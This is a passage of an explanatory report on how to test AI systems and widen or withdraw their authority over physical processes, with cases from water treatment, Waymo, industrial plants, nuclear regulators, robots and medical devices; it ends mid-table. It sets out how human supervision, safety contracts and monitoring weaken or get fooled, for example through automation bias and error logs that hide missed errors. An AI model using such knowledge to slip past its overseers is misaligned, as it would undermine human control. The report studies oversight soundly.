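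*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) sensibly suggests fixing the workflow when the stages of a task are stable and known beforehand. The plant's chlorine dosing, which happens every 15 minutes, fits that description. Finding out why two sensors disagree has no such stages, so the plant could leave that to an agent that chooses its own steps and can read all the data but cannot move a valve.

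## Testing the system and changing its authority over time

A plant with a fixed dosing procedure still has to decide how closely to supervise the model. Close supervision takes up the operators' attention, but relaxing it too early may remove a check that was stopping serious errors. The plant should decide in advance what evidence would justify relaxing supervision, because it is easy to mistake several months without problems for proof that less supervision is safe.

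### What to measure

An average success rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose that two dosing models each get 0.5% of settings wrong, or about 175 a year. The first model errs at random. The second is wrong only during the 44 hours when the river is at its muddiest. The operator can avoid the second model's errors by taking over in muddy water, but can't tell when to take over from the first.

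Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this difference in software agents. They gave 15 models two sets of tasks, one involving web research and the other customer service, and ran every task five times. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)².

An agent that succeeds in nine runs out of ten on every task has a consistency score of (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth has the same 90% average success rate but scores 1. An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so consistency is only useful alongside the success rate.

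Two years of new models made the agents much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Agents that could do a task often failed when they tried it again, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the models allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Rabanser and colleagues also tested the agents outside normal conditions by making tools fail, renaming data fields and rewording instructions. Most agents handled the technical faults well, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. For the water plant, the equivalent tests would include floods, frozen sensors and missing readings.

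Error severity needs its own measure, because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1% can have an excellent average score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting each measure separately, including how often the system recovers and how long it takes to reach a safe state. It also recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before testing begins, so that no one lowers the standard after a disappointing result.

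The plant also has to measure how many errors its supervisors miss. If operators catch 80% of serious errors, five times as many would reach the water without supervision, so a good safety record under supervision may be due more to the operators than to the model.

### How much a clean record proves

Serious errors are so rare that the plant may not have seen any when it has to decide. Let *p* now be the chance that a single decision is seriously wrong. If decisions are independent, the chance that *n* of them in a row are all free of serious errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce such a record 5% of the time is found from

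(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. To show that the model makes fewer than one serious error in 10,000 decisions, the plant needs about 30,000 decisions with no serious errors, which takes ten months at 96 a day. If one serious error occurs, the plant needs about 47,000 decisions in total, or 16 months.

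The fictional model makes exactly one serious error in 10,000 decisions, so it has a 5% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, it would have to make fewer than one in 285,000. The plant can make the test easier to pass by limiting what the model can do. In the earlier example of a daily approved range, only 0.5 of the 3.5 serious errors a year fell inside the range. If the plant counts only those, the chance of ten months without one rises to about 65%.

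The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice every serious error. If the plant's tests detect only half of them, 30,000 apparently clean decisions show only that the rate of serious errors is below one in 5,000. Consecutive doses are also not independent, because they share the same river and sensors. If all 30,000 decisions were made during ten dry months, they provide no evidence about how the system performs in a flood.

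For driving deaths, the numbers are far larger. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, started from the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that driverless cars are at least as safe takes

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, because the random variation in a count shrinks only slowly as the count grows. At the human rate, those deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety by test-driving alone before they release a car.

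### Ways to learn faster

Developers can get evidence sooner by counting milder events. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, Bishop (2016) argued that crashes were a better measure than deaths, since driverless cars would still have seat belts and airbags. About a million miles would then be enough to show that a driverless car crashes no more often than a human driver. Using crashes to judge the risk of death assumes that the same share of crashes is fatal whether a human or a computer is driving.

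Waymo's recent figures suggest that the proportion of injury crashes that are severe can change. About 5.6% of human drivers' injury crashes cause a serious injury or death, compared with about 1.6% of Waymo's, although the Waymo figure is based on only three crashes. Counting all injury crashes therefore understates the benefit here, but in another system a measure dominated by milder errors could hide a danger. For example, a dosing model might make fewer small errors than its predecessor but more large ones.

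Engineers can simulate a thousand floods in a night. To rely on the results, they have to assume that the simulated river, pumps and sensors behave like the real ones, and that somebody thought to include the situations that matter. They can check the first assumption by simulating days the plant has already recorded, but the second is harder to check.

Staged exposure starts with few users, easy conditions or tight limits and expands as results come in. This limits harm while people learn how the system performs, but it assumes that the early stages resemble the later ones. For example, a model that has dosed the water correctly all summer may not have been tested during autumn floods.

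Evidence gathered before a system operates also counts. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, another mailing-list post, objects that Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats miles driven as the only evidence about a car's safety. Developers take many precautions before a car operates, and miles without accidents add to the confidence those precautions justify. But the post also warns that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

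### From offline test to working alone

A plant can combine these methods in six stages. The criteria in this table are invented, but they show what a plant should decide before it starts.

| Stage | What the model may do | What it must show before entering |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Calculate doses from old records | The records include floods and were not used in training |
| Simulation | Control a simulated plant | No more than 0.5% of offline settings are wrong |
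| Shadow mode | Read live data, while its output controls nothing | Safe doses in every simulated flood, sensor fault and pump failure |
| Advice only | Suggest doses to an operator, who sets the pump | 30,000 shadow settings without a serious error inside the approved range |
| Limited control with supervision | Set the pump within fixed limits while an operator watches | Operators reject at least 45 of 50 dangerous test suggestions |
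| Limited control alone | Set the pump within the same limits, with alarms and a safety layer | A year in which no serious error needed an operator to stop it, and working backups |

Shadow mode is the safest way to collect 30,000 real decisions, because the model's mistakes harm nobody. But the water responds only to the operator's dose, so if the model proposes 2.4 milligrams per litre and the operator sets 1.8, nobody sees what 2.4 would have done. An engineer has to work out which dose was better, since treating every disagreement as the model's error would assume that the operator is always right. Shadow mode also can't reveal problems that build up through the model's own actions, such as overcorrecting each time the chlorine level moves.

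The operator should not see the model's doses at this stage. Automation bias would lead an operator who saw them to agree with some wrong ones, and the agreement rate would then overstate the model's accuracy. Automation bias is also why the test suggestions in the advice stage must include plausible but dangerous doses.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a different scale, based on how people and the AI system share the work. At Level 1 the system assists people by providing information (1A) or supporting their decisions (1B). At Level 2 it works with them by cooperating on assigned tasks (2A) or collaborating on a shared problem (2B). At Level 3 it decides and acts on its own, and a person can override it at 3A but not at 3B. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning gives guidance only for Levels 1 and 2.

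The plant's advice stage matches Level 1B, and limited control falls between 2A and 3A, depending on the operator's role. Shadow mode has no equivalent because EASA's levels classify the finished application, not the steps in testing it. A developer chooses the level as part of the design and has to supply the evidence for it. Years of flying without trouble are not enough to move a system from 2B to 3A.

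### When to take authority back

Evidence about a system stops being valid when the system or its surroundings change. If a supplier retrains the model after nine months without errors, that record applies to a model the plant no longer uses. Engineers may be able to argue that some of the evidence still holds after a small change, but they should make that argument before installing the update.

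| Event | What the plant does |
|---|---|
| New model version | Repeats the offline and simulation tests, then returns to shadow mode |
| New sensor, pump or chemical | Returns to shadow mode until the readings and doses match hand tests |
| River conditions outside the tested range | Returns to advice only until they pass |
| Ten or more wrong settings in a week | Returns to advice only and looks for drift |
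| A serious error, even if something stopped it | Switches to the backup controller and investigates |

The plant cannot rely on serious errors to reveal drift, because there are only about 3.5 a year and even a doubling might go unnoticed for many months. Ordinary wrong settings are common enough to use as a warning, since the model normally makes about 3.4 a week. If these errors are independent, ten or more would occur by chance in a single week only about once in eight years, whereas a drifting sensor could cause ten in two and a half hours. Someone still has to find the wrong settings by comparing the doses with hand tests or a second sensor.

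Software should make most of these demotions automatically, but a person should approve every promotion, because an unjustified promotion may harm the town while an unnecessary demotion only takes up some of the operators' time. The plant must also keep enough trained staff to take the work back, or nobody will dare to use the triggers.

### How Waymo removed its safety drivers

Waymo first tested its cars with trained operators on board. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the company decides separately whether each software configuration is ready for a specific vehicle, use and set of driving conditions. It examines the car's abilities in most detail before removing the operator, because nobody will be there to correct a mistake. Waymo bases its decision on both test results and engineering judgement, not on a single number.

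Driverless rides opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. California adds its own stages, with separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies hold permits to test with a driver, six have received permits to test without one and three have received permits to deploy driverless cars. Cruise lost both of its driverless permits. The state's utilities commission also has separate requirements for free pilot rides and rides with fares (CPUC, 2026).

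By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

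The last row means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance.

An independent study supports the main result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Results for police-reportable crashes differed by city, with 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. More than four-fifths of Waymo's miles are too recent to be in the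 study.

Crash counts can mislead without mileage figures. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while crashes per mile fell. Companies do not have to publish their mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo does, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

The human injury rate needs adjusting too, because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes. Without Waymo's upward correction, the difference would shrink from 82% to about 74%, which is still large. The human average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so the comparison does not show whether Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. The comparison also pools many software versions, so it is weak evidence about the latest one, and the cars had remote helpers throughout.

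Yarin and Anand, who used to work on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, raise a different objection in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026). A ride can go badly wrong for a passenger without the car hitting anything. Crash rates also don't count incidents like the one during the San Francisco blackout, when a stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance.

### Waymo's removal from freeways

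Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because its cars have driven too few miles on freeways. In November 2025, the company opened freeway rides to a select group of riders before offering them more widely, according to ABC11's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area* (2025). Restricting the riders limited how many people were exposed to an unknown fault, but it did not control whether a car would meet a closed lane.

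In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars after at least 13 had driven into freeway construction zones (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). The corrections were not enough, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. In another incident, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

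Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. The California halt was its second there that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*).

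Waymo says the Highway 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a trigger based on crashes would have missed them. The DMV acted on near misses and withdrew authority only where those near misses had occurred, so the cars could still use the streets where their record is strong. The failed correction in June shows why a repaired system should have to pass its tests again before it regains authority.

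### Tying authority to evidence automatically

Between formal reviews, a system may keep acting on evidence that is no longer valid. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a "runtime assurance contract", a written policy that software applies before each important action. The contract lists mandatory conditions. If any condition fails or its status is unknown, the system must not take the action. It must instead try again, switch to another component, call a person, wait or stop.

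At the water plant, the conditions might be that the sensor readings are recent, the current model version has passed its tests for this kind of river water, and an operator has approved the day's reference dose. If an action needs review, a qualified person must be available to review it before the deadline, and silence never counts as approval. An approval lapses if the data, the rules or the proposed action change. High confidence from the model cannot make up for a failed condition, and the model cannot change the contract.

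Zabolotnii contrasts this with combining warning signs into a single risk score. In one software vendor's example, the system quarantines a message if the weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. The probability that the message is asking for someone's password has a weight of 0.45, so even a probability of 85% adds only 0.38 to the score, and the message gets through if the other two probabilities are low.

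The tests used simulated software work, not physical equipment. In the first, a coding agent proposed 174 invented file changes, half of them unsafe. With the vendor's example settings, the score rule let through 56 of the 63 changes that should have been blocked outright, while the contract let through none. But when Zabolotnii tuned the score rule with hindsight, it produced the same decisions as the contract in every case. For simple yes-or-no warnings like these, the two rules give the same result whenever one warning is enough to reach the threshold.

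The contract did worse on 124 cases that another company's AI model wrote without seeing the checks. It let through 35 of 79 unsafe changes. Zabolotnii then excluded harmless placeholder passwords and cases outside the checks' purpose, which left 62 unsafe changes. The contract missed 16 of these, or about a quarter. The tuned score rule missed the same ones, because neither rule can act on a danger that no check detects.

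In a third test, the contract's decisions matched those of two AI reviewers on all 72 attempts to merge code, but so did the decisions of a conventional workflow with the same records and review policy. The contract has therefore shown no advantage over a well-designed ordinary system. Its practical use is to make a plant write down the evidence each permission depends on, and to withdraw the permission when that evidence expires.

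### When supervisors relax on their own

Supervision often weakens without anyone deciding that it should. An operator who has tested the water by hand every hour for six months and found nothing wrong starts testing every two hours, then once a shift. The same process may partly explain why experienced Claude Code users increasingly use automatic approval. The Uber operator in Tempe had also stopped watching the road, although her instructions had not changed.

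The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a related process the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had repeatedly seen damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Because each flight returned safely, they gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

An uneventful period is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. At 3.5 serious errors a year, even if nobody checked anything, the plant would have a 75% chance of going a month without one and about a 42% chance of going a quarter.

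Relaxed checking also makes the error log a misleading guide to whether less checking is safe. Suppose operators catch 80% of the 3.5 serious errors a year, so the log records 2.8 and 0.7 reach the water. If the operators become careless and catch only 40%, the log records 1.4 and 2.1 reach the water. The model seems twice as reliable, but the town's risk has tripled. A manager who reads only the log might then cut supervision further.

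Test faults can break this cycle by revealing that the catch rate has fallen from 80% to 40%. The plant should also record when operators do their checks and compare this with the schedule. If hourly tests are more frequent than necessary, the plant can reduce them openly, using the same kind of evidence it would require for any other increase in autonomy.

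## How the measures are combined in plants, robots and medical devices

The fictional water plant can use every measure at once because its numbers are invented and its checks cost nothing. Operators of real equipment have to choose among them, and their choices differ widely. A chemical plant in Japan has let an AI model move two valves for more than four years without human approval for each movement, while American nuclear power stations give their language models no access to the controls.

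### What nine security agencies advise for plants

In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies published voluntary guidance on operational technology. It sorts uses of AI with the Purdue model, an established scheme that divides a plant's computers into levels by how close they are to the equipment.

| Level | What is there | Typical uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data for training models |
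| 1 | Local controllers | Small trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Control-room screens and supervisory systems | Early warnings of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide systems | Maintenance forecasts and advice to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that analyse data and help with office work |

Apart from the small models at level 1, almost all of these uses produce warnings or advice. The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them and because an AI system may respond too slowly for the process. They are stricter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

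Human oversight helps only if the person catches errors, and the approval experiments give reason to doubt that people do. The agencies warn that operators may come to rely on the AI and lose the skill to run the plant without it. They recommend training staff to check its output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

They also prefer data to flow one way, so that the plant sends out what the AI needs and the AI has no permanent connection back in. This suits a model that forecasts maintenance, but a model that controls a pump has to send it commands. Operators who want AI to control equipment must therefore either run the model inside the plant's own network or allow a connection back in and check everything that arrives through it.

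The agencies advise falling back to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds set in advance for when to switch. Emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Before adopting AI, plant operators should consider whether an established technology would do the job, because AI adds new ways for the plant to fail.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google moved from AI advice to direct AI control of its data centre cooling within two years. The cooling systems use pumps, chillers and cooling towers to remove heat from thousands of servers. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that learned from past sensor readings how different settings affect energy use. Other networks predicted the temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not push the building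 outside its operating limits. In a live test, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40%.

The operators found that vetting and carrying out each recommendation took too much effort. Google therefore let the system control the cooling itself (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). Every five minutes, the AI received readings from thousands of sensors and looked for the settings that would use the least energy. It discarded any action in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against limits the operators had defined.

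Google's cloud then sent the chosen settings to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own limits before applying them. This second check would still work if the cloud software failed or sent a corrupted command. If the AI broke a limit anyway, the system moved smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also return to conventional rules at any time.

The energy saving grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. Google had confined the AI to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. The 30% is an average across several data centres, while the 40% came from a test of the earlier system, so they are not evidence that direct control saved less than advice.

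It is unclear how Google runs its cooling now. Data Centre Magazine (2026) says that operators review and carry out the system's recommendations, with more automation planned. Either Google has gone back to using AI only to advise operators at some sites, or the magazine is describing the older system.

### A distillation column under AI control

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. It purifies the butadiene in a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Rain or snow could upset this balance, and conventional automation had never been able to maintain it.

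The industrial supplier Yokogawa built a replacement using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The model practised on a simulator, where its mistakes did no harm. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then tested it on records of past operation, including past problems, and on live data, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. For six months, the operators typed in the model's settings when they accepted them, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

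The model controlled the valves directly only after this. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limit what the model can do, and the plant kept its existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown. Operators can also stop the AI and return to the normal control system.

In early 2022 the model ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or a batch below standard. Operators adjusting the valves every 15 minutes would have had to set them 3,360 times in that period. Yokogawa (2023) reports that over the following year the model kept working through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and used 40% less steam than manual control. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years without causing a problem.

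All these results come from the supplier and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article. Four years without a problem are also statistically compatible with a true rate of one problem every 16 months. Still, this is much stronger evidence than a simulation, because the model had to deal with real weather, changing raw materials and maintenance shutdowns.

The operators' reactions show how hard it is to supervise a model whose decisions may be better than their own. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an employee recalls several phone calls from operators during the 35 days, asking whether they could stop the AI. It was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of, and a good move can look like a mistake. An operator who has to phone for permission loses time, so a plant should make clear that anyone on shift may stop the AI without asking.

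The staff are now comfortable with the model, and one of them rates it 100% reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment on complacency suggests that such trust is risky, so the interlocks matter more as the operators relax.

### What nuclear regulators accept

Nuclear regulators in Britain and the United States say their existing rules can accommodate AI, but so far AI has little direct influence on reactors. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) spent seven months discussing two proposed uses of AI with nuclear companies: finding defects in X-ray images of welds and sorting radioactive waste. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) identifies no fundamental reason why either use would conflict with British regulation.

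Both models would do one narrow task and stop learning before anyone installs them, which makes them easier to check than a general-purpose model. Even so, if the weld model misses a defect, a weak weld may go into service, whereas a false alarm leads to a repeat inspection. The model is also difficult to train because careful manufacturing leaves few defective welds to learn from. ONR suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing them only where experience shows they are unnecessary.

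Research commissioned by ONR found that there is not yet a suitable way to assure the safety and security of AI whose failure would have significant consequences. It also concluded that many uses are possible if the AI works alongside other technology, and ONR sees signs that a well-designed overall system could provide enough protection in some cases. These findings are not a formal regulatory position, and ONR (2026) says that an independent team will judge each real application.

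The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides, and concluded in 2024 that they were "generally sufficient" for AI, though some areas needed clarification. The NRC still held this position in November 2026, although its website now calls the technology "super intelligence". NRC's *Super Intelligence* attributes the new name to an executive order and says it covers the same systems as before.

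The gaps become more serious if AI takes on safety functions. Nuclear Engineering International lists the testing of AI-based safety systems before a reactor starts up as one of these gaps, and such tests would have to cover software malfunctions. A commentator in Fierce Network argues that the NRC, by expanding its research programme, is implicitly conceding that AI fails differently from conventional software.

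American nuclear power stations have adopted AI for paperwork. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon and industry groups made a document assistant available across the US nuclear fleet, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes IEEE Spectrum as saying that people oversee this assistant and its main rival, and that neither is involved in plant operations. The assistants cannot move a control rod, but a wrong answer can still mislead an engineer.

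### AutoRT: robots that choose their own tasks

A robot in an office encounters more varied situations than a valve in a chemical plant, so its designers cannot list every dangerous action in advance. Google DeepMind faced this problem with AutoRT, a system that sent robots round office buildings to collect training data (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024, *AutoRT: Embodied Foundation Models for Large Scale Orchestration of Robotic Agents*).

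A model that interprets images described what the robot could see, and a language model proposed tasks, such as wiping a table. The language model then compared each proposal with a written "robot constitution". Under these rules, the robot must not harm people, should avoid tasks involving living things or sharp objects, and could use only its one arm. The language model rejected unsuitable tasks and decided whether the robot could try the others alone or needed a person's help.

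Since the constitution was an instruction and did not enforce limits, Google DeepMind added protections that did not depend on the model. A robot stopped automatically if the force on its joints exceeded a limit, and a person with a physical off switch kept every working robot in sight. One person supervised three to five robots. By the fan-out formula, one person can manage five robots only if each can work alone for at least four times as long as the person takes to deal with it.

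Over seven months, AutoRT used more than 50 robots, up to 20 at a time, and collected about 77,000 trials. A simple scripted program moved the robot's arm in about 73,000 of them and succeeded 21% of the time. People operating the robots remotely succeeded in 82% of about 3,000 trials. RT-2, a robot foundation model, controlled 936 trials and succeeded in less than 5%.

AutoRT is good evidence that a language model can choose tasks for a supervised fleet of robots, but weak evidence about letting a foundation model move their arms. The low success rates were tolerable because the robots were collecting data and failures, such as not picking up a sponge, were harmless.

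### Foundation models at work

Newer models control robots far more reliably than RT-2 did, and companies have begun to charge for the work these robots do. In early 2026 the Californian start-up Weave Robotics launched Isaac 0, a robot that folds laundry in people's homes. It stands in one place, which removes the risk of a fall or a collision in the hallway. Its model decides how to grasp and fold each garment, and an employee can take over remotely for a few seconds to correct its mistakes.

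Remote correction works here because fixing a badly folded shirt can wait. It would do little to protect a child who reached between the arms, since the employee might not be watching and could not react in time. A home robot therefore also needs limits on force and speed that take effect immediately. Remote help also complicates any claim about the robot's reliability, because the employee may have helped produce a neat pile of laundry.

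Factories offer a more controlled setting. Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina in about 1,250 hours of operation. The robots placed each part in a fixture for other machines to weld. The task was narrow and repetitive, with a known place for every part, so the robots had far fewer decisions to make than AutoRT's. Figure's targets were more than 99% correct placements and no human interventions in a shift, but the total number of parts does not show how often the robots met them.

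### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. They have to replace it day and night, and too much insulin can make them lose consciousness. An automated system connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump. It usually adjusts the dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day, which is too often for a person to approve each dose.

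Control-IQ, a widely used system from the American company Tandem, predicts glucose half an hour ahead. It reduces the steady flow of insulin if the prediction is below 112.5 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), stops it below 70, and increases it above 160. If the prediction exceeds 180, it can also give an extra dose, at most once an hour. Engineers wrote these rules rather than training a model to learn them, but Control-IQ is still error-prone in practice, because nobody can predict when the sensor will give a misleading reading.

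The extra dose is only 60% of what the system calculates that the person needs to reach 110 mg/dL, and never more than 6 units. Suppose that one unit lowers someone's glucose by 50 mg/dL and that the prediction is 230. The extra dose is then

0.6 × (230 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.44 units,

which lowers glucose by 72 mg/dL. If the prediction is right, glucose falls to a safe 158. But if the sensor is reading 100 too high, the true value falls from 130 to 58, which is dangerously low, while the screen shows 158 and no alarm sounds. The dose limit makes this error smaller without preventing it.

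The person wearing the pump is both the supervisor and the one at risk. They still enter meals into the pump, because insulin under the skin acts too slowly for the system to wait until glucose rises. An alarm warns them if the system predicts low glucose within 15 minutes, and they can eat sugar, which works faster than stopping the pump. If sensor readings stop arriving for 20 minutes, the pump returns to a schedule of doses fixed beforehand.

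Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested Control-IQ in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. Among the 112 participants who used it, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71%. It stayed at 59% among the 56 who had a sensor and a pump without this automation. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had an episode of severely low blood sugar, but one Control-IQ user developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin.

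Another system, the iLet, leaves even less to the user. It sets its first doses from the person's weight and then adjusts them based on glucose readings. The user enters only whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller. In a 13-week trial of 326 people, which the Bionic Pancreas Research Group published in 2022, a blood measure of average glucose fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with standard care. Episodes of severe low blood glucose were more frequent with the iLet (17.7 per 100 person-years, compared with 10.8), although chance could explain the difference.

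Both trials give stronger evidence of benefit than the plant and robot results because participants were randomly assigned to receive the automation, but they were too short and too small to measure rare failures. In 2024 a faulty phone app drained the batteries of Tandem insulin pumps and made some shut down early, and the US Food and Drug Administration counted 224 reported injuries. A stopped pump cannot deliver too much insulin, but the lack of insulin may endanger the user after several hours.

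Faulty sensors can cause harm on a larger scale. In November 2025 Abbott warned that about three million of its glucose sensors might give falsely low readings. It had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths possibly linked to them, though not necessarily among people using automated pumps. An automated pump that acts on a falsely low reading will withhold insulin, and its user may make matters worse by eating sugar. A finger-prick test gives the user an independent reading, if something prompts them to do one.

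### Autonomous surgery under supervision

Surgical robots in hospitals mostly copy a surgeon's hand movements. Researchers are now testing models that choose the movements themselves, so far with close supervision and no human patients. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed one such system at Johns Hopkins University and describe it in *SRT-H: A Hierarchical Framework for Autonomous Surgery via Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning*.

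SRT-H performs one phase of gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the duct and the artery that connect the gallbladder to the body. It was trained on about 17 hours of recorded demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. One model processes the video and generates the next instruction in words, such as to place a clip or to move an arm slightly left. A second model turns the instruction into movement. A surgeon can overrule the first model by speaking a correction, without taking over the instruments.

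In tests on eight gallbladders that had not appeared in training, the robot completed all 17 steps each time without human help. It took longer than an experienced surgeon and corrected its own mistakes about six times per operation. This is encouraging because a robot that can correct itself does not need to get every movement right. But it can only recover from mistakes that leave the tissue intact, such as a missed grasp, and not from cutting the wrong duct.

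Eight successes out of eight are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%. When human surgeons remove gallbladders, they injure the main bile duct in roughly three operations per thousand. By the rule of three, showing that a robot injures it less often would take about 1,000 operations without such an injury. The robot's eight operations were on organs from dead animals, which did not bleed or move with each breath.

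In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, Saeidi and colleagues (2022) used an earlier robot, STAR, to join sections of intestine in four live pigs. The robot proposed several plans for the stitches, a person chose one, and the robot carried it out. If the tissue moved too far, the person could start a new plan. As with the water plant's daily dosing plan, the person judged a whole plan instead of approving every stitch.

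### Why the combinations differ

How quickly harm can occur determines which human checks are possible. ENEOS's operators had 15 minutes between adjustments, so they could review every setting during the trial period. A surgical robot can cut an artery in a fraction of a second, so a surgeon has to approve the plan beforehand or stop the movement before the blades close. An insulin pump user has time to respond to an alarm but can't approve 288 doses a day, some of which are delivered during sleep.

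How much the AI may do alone depends partly on whether its mistakes can be reversed. The distillation column can usually recover from a poor valve setting, and the plant can hold back substandard butadiene. Insulin cannot be removed from the body, although sugar can counter it, so the pump may give only part of the calculated correction. A cut duct cannot be restored to its original state, so eight operations without an uncorrected mistake do not justify giving the surgical robot the freedom that ENEOS gives its model.

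Designers can rely heavily on an off switch when a machine can stop safely, as AutoRT's robots usually could. Systems that control data-centre cooling or insulin delivery need a fallback that keeps doing the job in a simpler way, because a data centre heats up without cooling and a person with type 1 diabetes soon needs more insulin. A surgical robot can often hold still safely, but somebody must be ready to operate if a vessel starts to bleed.

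The quality of sensing limits all of these measures. A chemical plant can measure level, temperature, pressure and flow with separate instruments, so a faulty reading often conflicts with another. AutoRT's supervisors could see the room for themselves. The insulin pump normally depends on one sensor, which also drives the alarms. If smoke or blood blocks the surgical model's view, it may also block the view of a surgeon supervising through the robot's camera.

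The table compares one plant, one robot fleet and two medical systems. None of them has both wide authority and full autonomy. The insulin pump acts alone all night, but it controls only one drug, within tight limits. AutoRT could attempt thousands of different tasks, but only with a person in sight.

| | ENEOS distillation column | AutoRT robots | Control-IQ insulin pump | SRT-H surgical robot |
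|---|---|---|---|---|
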